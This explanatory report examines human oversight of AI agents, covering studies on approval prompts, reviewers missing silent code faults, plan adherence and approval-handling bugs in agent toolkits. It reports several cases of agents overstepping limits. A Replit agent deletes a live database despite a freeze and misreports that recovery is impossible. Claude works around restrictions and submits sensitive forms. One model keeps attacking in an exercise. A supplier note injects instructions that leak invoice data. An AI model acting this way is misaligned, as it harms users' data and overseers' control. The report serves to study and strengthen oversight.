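The automated review in this study flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked the flagged actions instead of asking for approval, it would have stopped all the unrequested ones, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks flagged actions and lets the agent find another way, so people have fewer chances to approve a mistake. Yan used a single set of automated decisions for everyone, so the perfect detection rate may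 not hold for other tasks.

People in this study blocked far more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, probably because the task was easier. More than a third of the proposed actions were unrequested, and the prompts described them in plain language. Anthropic's test had only one dangerous command in a whole session. Some of the actions Yan counted as going too far were also arguably helpful. One was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who decided on every action allowed. They blocked about 68% of the others.

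The advantage of approving every action over setting rules remained after a correction for multiple comparisons, but that of automated review didn't. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the original sample gave similar results. The actions were simulated, so nobody risked their own money or messages.

People were also more cautious when supervising agents on deceptive websites. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they ended tasks when the agent behaved unexpectedly. Ending a task avoids harm but may leave the work unfinished. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live view of its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

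### Finding faults in finished work

Reviewers often make checks that could never reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people as each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

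People fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| What the person did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

For the other two fixes, people found the fault some other way. The largest drop was between cases where people checked anything and cases where they checked something relevant. In 23 cases, people only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work.

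In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but couldn't reveal the error. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, counting the records in the new database won't reveal that a batch has the day and month swapped. Looking at the new dates may not help either, since 3 July is as believable as 7 March. The reviewer has to compare some of the new records with the originals.

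People who missed a fault were usually still confident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but mainly for comparing tasks by the same person. People who fixed a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

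Success rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after people had seen how their earlier programs did. Their later checks were better targeted, but not more frequent. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

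A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. The faults also varied in difficulty, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

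Experienced developers seem to recognise the problem. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, and 13 were concerned about subtle faults that pass review, the most common worry. But the users didn't want constant interruptions, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones.

These findings suggest that the agent's request to delete the old database should include more evidence than "Verification passed." The agent could show 20 randomly chosen customers with their old and new records side by side, including any columns it had left out. The missing customer numbers would then appear as an empty column in every row. Software should choose the customers and display the records, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's judgment of what is important.

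### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions, stop it safely and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias.

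The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and required most of these systems to comply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Moving a customer database wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the agent in the example.

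A permission prompt lets a person stop an agent, which meets one part of Article 14, but Anthropic's testers had that power and approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that passing the tests didn't prove the code was correct, but they still missed most of the silent faults. A company could measure how effective its oversight is by occasionally planting a harmless fault in a plan or a batch of records and recording whether the reviewer finds it.

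## Does planning further ahead make an agent safer?

If an agent plans further ahead, its supervisors have more to inspect before anything goes wrong. But planning also makes an agent better at whatever it is trying to do, whether or not that is what people want. The experiments on how often agents should plan didn't measure harm, so the answer depends on what supervisors can learn from a plan and on whether agents follow their plans.

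### What a supervisor gains from a longer plan

A plan lets people see the agent's intended steps together, before the agent has done any damage. An employee who approves the database agent's commands one at a time may have no reason to object to an export that leaves out the old customer numbers. If the plan also describes how the agent will match the new records with the originals, the employee can see that the agent will need those numbers.

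The company can also rehearse a plan by running all 40 steps on a copy of the database and counting the orders no longer linked to a customer. An agent that picks each action as it goes can practise on a copy too, but a successful rehearsal is weaker evidence that the real run will go well, because the agent may choose different actions on the real database.

A long plan also gives early notice of irreversible steps. If a backup takes 15 minutes and each step takes 30 seconds, the company needs to know about a deletion 30 steps ahead to have the backup ready without delaying the job. An agent that plans just its next action gives notice of a deletion only when it is about to carry it out.

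### What a longer plan leaves out

A plan covers only what the agent foresees. If the new system cuts off notes after 500 characters, the agent could plan for an hour without considering that possibility. Copying ten customers into a test table takes seconds and would reveal the problem, and the agent can remove the copies afterwards. When an action is this easy to reverse, trying it may be safer than planning for longer. The same isn't true of deleting records or emailing customers.

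People may also review a longer plan less carefully. If a busy employee gives any plan two minutes, a ten-step plan gets 12 seconds per step and a 40-step plan gets three. Outlining the routine copying instead of detailing it would leave the employee more time to check the deletion.

Even a careful reading of an agent's plan may reveal little about whether the agent will succeed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate agents' plans for household chores in ALFWorld from 0 to 3. The ratings hardly predicted which tasks succeeded, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. However, most plans scored well, which left little variation in the ratings to correlate with success, and human readers might judge plans better.

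### Whose costs the agent counts

An agent can follow the stopping rule perfectly and still stop planning too early for its supervisor, because the rule doesn't specify whose costs to count. Suppose the database agent has a plan for switching the company's programs to the new database. There is a 5% chance that the plan contains a fault, which ten more minutes of planning would find. If the agent goes ahead with the fault, it will spend 60 minutes repairing it. Counting only the agent's time, the value of more planning is

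0.05 × 60 − 10 = −7 minutes,

so the agent stops planning and acts. But the fault would also prevent 200 customers from placing orders, and each of them would lose ten minutes. Including their 2,000 minutes gives

0.05 × (60 + 2,000) − 10 = 93 minutes,

so the agent should keep planning. The probabilities are the same in both calculations.

Delays to other people can also be a reason to act sooner. If the company's shop is closed during the move and 20 customers are waiting at any time, ten more minutes of planning takes up 200 minutes of their time and ten of the agent's, or 210 in total. The value of planning is then 103 − 210 = −107 minutes. Telling an agent to plan for longer therefore doesn't make up for its failure to consider other people. The agent has to count both the harm to them that planning might prevent and the delay that planning causes them.

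More planning does not make an agent safer if it has the wrong goal. The value of computation measures improvement by the agent's own standard, U. Suppose somebody tells the database agent to make the new database as small as possible. With a minute to plan, it removes duplicate records, which the company wanted. With an hour, it realises that the order history takes up the most space, and works out how to remove it without disrupting any program. The longer plan achieves the stated goal better but does the company far more harm. A person who reads the plan might notice the mistake, but then the safety comes from that person's review, which the agent's planning only makes possible.

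Recognising a possible harm doesn't help much if the agent gives it too little weight when deciding what to do. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had taken misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models pursued no goal other than solving the exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but kept attacking. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

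### Do agents follow their plans?

When a person approves the outline "copy, verify, switch, delete," the agent still chooses the commands. It may also depart from the outline, because in most systems the plan is only text in the agent's context. Liu and colleagues call such plans advisory because nothing enforces them.

Some of the choices left open are important. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records, which changes which people an analysis covers. Similarly, the database agent could drop customers without a valid email address and still report that it had copied the records.

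Oota and colleagues measured how often agents follow their own plans. Three models wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time, as in ReAct. A program counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in the right order, even if it took other actions in between. In household chores, software repair and one set of web tasks, the agents followed between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model and the tasks. In WebArena, another set of web tasks, they followed between 42% and 68%.

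Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some drop is expected because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent that follows each step 82% of the time, independently, will follow 37% of five-step plans but only 25% of seven-step plans. The measured drop was steeper, perhaps because harder tasks have longer plans. An agent therefore probably wouldn't follow a 40-step plan exactly if nothing enforced it.

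The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The program's agreement with them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

Oota and colleagues also tested software that gave agents one planned step at a time. This guaranteed the order of the steps, but the agents didn't always finish. With a fixed plan in ALFWorld, they completed every step in 54% to 73% of tasks before reaching their action limit. An unfinished plan can be dangerous. If the database agent stops halfway through the switch, some programs will save new orders in the old database and others in the new one.

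Departures from a plan can also be sensible. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues instructed coding agents to change the code first and then write a test that reproduced the fault. One model, Devstral-small, wrote the test first anyway, which is usually the better order. But a supervisor who approved one order can't rely on that approval if the agent follows another, even a reasonable one. Agents also complied less on a harder set of software tasks, by 13% on average.

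Liu and colleagues score compliance from 0 to 1 by combining three fractions: how many of the planned stages the agent carried out, how many came in the right order, and how far it kept to the planned kinds of work. The score is the cube root of their product. If the database agent skips verification but does everything else as planned, it scores

(0.75 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.83.

If it verifies the copy only after deleting the original, it scores 0.91. Both scores are high even though either change could lose the company's data, so a supervisor needs to know which steps the agent changed as well as how many.

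Replanning makes adherence to a plan harder to define. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has a language model compare an agent's actions with its first plan until the agent replans, and then with each new plan. This is a fair test of whether the agent does what it last said it would do, but an agent could pass it by abandoning the plan a person approved and following a new one. For oversight, the agent's actions should be compared with the last plan a person approved.

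### Fixed plans and plans open to revision

Oota and colleagues also compared agents that had to follow a fixed plan with agents that could revise the rest of the plan after each step. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the fixed plan first.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 55.6 / 63.3 | 55.0 / 66.2 | 51.5 / 55.0 |
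| Mind2Web (websites) | 4.8 / 5.3 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 11.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 37.2 / 39.5 | 30.3 / 23.9 | 24.7 / 17.0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 37.2 / 38.9 | 36.4 / 31.5 | 29.0 / 36.4 |

Revising the plan helped in seven of the 12 comparisons and hurt in five, and the averages were almost the same, at 32.6% with revision and 31.7% without. Revision helped all three models in ALFWorld, where an agent has to search for objects without knowing in advance where they are. DeepSeek did slightly better with revision on every set of tasks, while the other two models often did better with a fixed plan.

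Fixed plans therefore didn't reduce success much overall, and they make oversight easier because a company can approve and rehearse the same steps the agent will later carry out. But a fixed plan for the database would have deleted the loyalty points that an employee added halfway through. An agent that could revise its plan might have saved them, but nobody would have approved the revised plan.

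A company can get most of both benefits by limiting what the agent may revise without approval. The database agent could export a batch again or change the order of the batches without asking. It would need new approval to move the deletion, skip verification or change what verification compares.

### Permitted steps that add up to something forbidden

An agent can also break a restriction through steps that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Misleading text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send files, so nothing in the request shows that it is forbidden.

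A longer plan would help if it already contained the forbidden combination of steps, because a reader could see them together. It wouldn't have helped in this example, because the problem arose during execution. The original plan to add up the totals and send them would have looked fine.

Hossain and colleagues tested what a reviewer needs to see at that point. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

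| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

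The last screen showed, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the user's instructions.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Organising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organising the facts made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens.

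People also refused more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the rates in the table still applied, replacing the simplest screen with the most detailed one would stop about three more unsafe requests and block about 58 more legitimate ones. The most detailed screen is therefore worth using when an agent asks to send confidential files, but not for routine steps. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may also pay less attention than these volunteers did.

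The facts on the last screen come from software that tracks what went into each file. If the agent makes a file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, the software records

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L(z) is everything that went into z. The new file therefore inherits the history of all its sources, even if the agent used only part of them. The software then classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In a separate test with scripted cases, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as unknown.

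Hossain and colleagues also had the software block every violation and unknown action by two agents running on small models. The number of runs in which unsafe actions went ahead fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The software caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when part of the record was missing. A company's ordinary tools may leave similar gaps in the record.

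### Does the agent do what the person decided?

Even a well-informed human decision protects people only if the system follows it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents comply with human approvals and refusals. They gave three recent models 100 customer-service cases each, running every case once with an approval and once with a refusal. The models finished 293 of the 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the refused actions.

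The software around the models was less reliable. When a single reply approved two parallel actions, Google's Agent Development Kit ran only one of them in all three tasks tested. CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, lost half of 672 approved actions when it resumed after a pause. Both faults can cause harm even though the system does less than it was told to. If a person approved a backup and a deletion together and only the deletion ran, the company could lose its data.

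Other approvals stayed in force when they should have lapsed. In banking tasks built with a third toolkit, Agno, a person approved a transfer on the condition that enough money remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went ahead in all four cases for every model. The same thing happened when the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved another instead. The system carried out the old transfer before processing the new message.

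Planning further ahead makes these failures more likely, because early approvals have more time to go out of date. Suppose that each step of the database move has a 1% chance that somebody changes something the deletion depends on. If an employee approves the deletion with the original plan, there is about a 32% chance that something will have changed after 39 steps. If the employee approves it after step 39, there is almost no time for anything to change before the deletion. The software should also check the conditions again immediately before it deletes anything.

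Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In 4 of 59 comparable workflows, the action went ahead after the person chose "Reject". One workflow published a social media post without checking the person's answer, and another recorded the rejection as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so a company that checked only whether the step existed would have missed the fault. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal problems, so the results don't show how common such faults are. A company can test for these faults by rejecting a harmless action and checking that it doesn't happen.

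### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that makes AI coding tools, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent said afterwards that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

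A longer plan probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion. SFist (2025) reports that the agent already had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Nothing suggests that it would have listed the deletion in a plan or kept to a plan that left it out. A review checkpoint would have helped if software had enforced it, but this one existed only as an instruction. The agent said it had panicked, but that is poor evidence of what went wrong, since it was also mistaken about whether the data could be restored.

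Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning-only mode, better ways to restore data, and separate databases for development and live use. The new mode, covered in September 2025 by AlternativeTo's *Replit launches Plan Mode for AI-assisted planning without code changes*, lets users plan without changing an app's code or data, according to Replit's *Plan Mode*. This protects the data during planning, but not after the agent starts building. An apparently later page of Replit's documentation describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to say explicitly if they want only a plan. The user's protection would then again depend partly on an instruction.

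According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said the separate databases would "categorically" prevent such a deletion. An agent working on a development copy can at worst delete the copy. Separating the databases is stronger protection than a plan because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. The agent moving customer records still needs enforced approval before the deletion, because its job is to change live data.

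### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In some cases it submitted a sensitive form, and in others it worked around a restriction on data or on one of its tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. It withheld many of the details, so it is hard to be sure what would have prevented each one.

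Planning for longer at the start would probably have done little about the restrictions, because an agent often doesn't know about a restriction until it meets one. More planning after that could make things worse, since an agent intent on finishing its task may use the time to find a way around the restriction. A plan to stop at any restriction and report it would have helped if the agent had followed it.

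A review checkpoint would have been more useful. Software could have required approval before the agent submitted any form, although the reviewer would have needed to recognize that the website was real. It could also have paused the task at each restriction until a person decided what to do. Anthropic had already built a similar check for attempts to escape a testing environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the check automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

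An agent that stopped at every obstacle would be useless, since long tasks are full of missing files and failed commands. Claude Code's auto mode allows an agent to look for a safer way to continue after a block. This is sensible when the check was too cautious, but not when somebody set the limit on purpose. An agent can make this distinction in advance when it plans. If the connection to the old database drops, it can try again. If the database denies access to customers' medical notes, it should leave them alone and ask.
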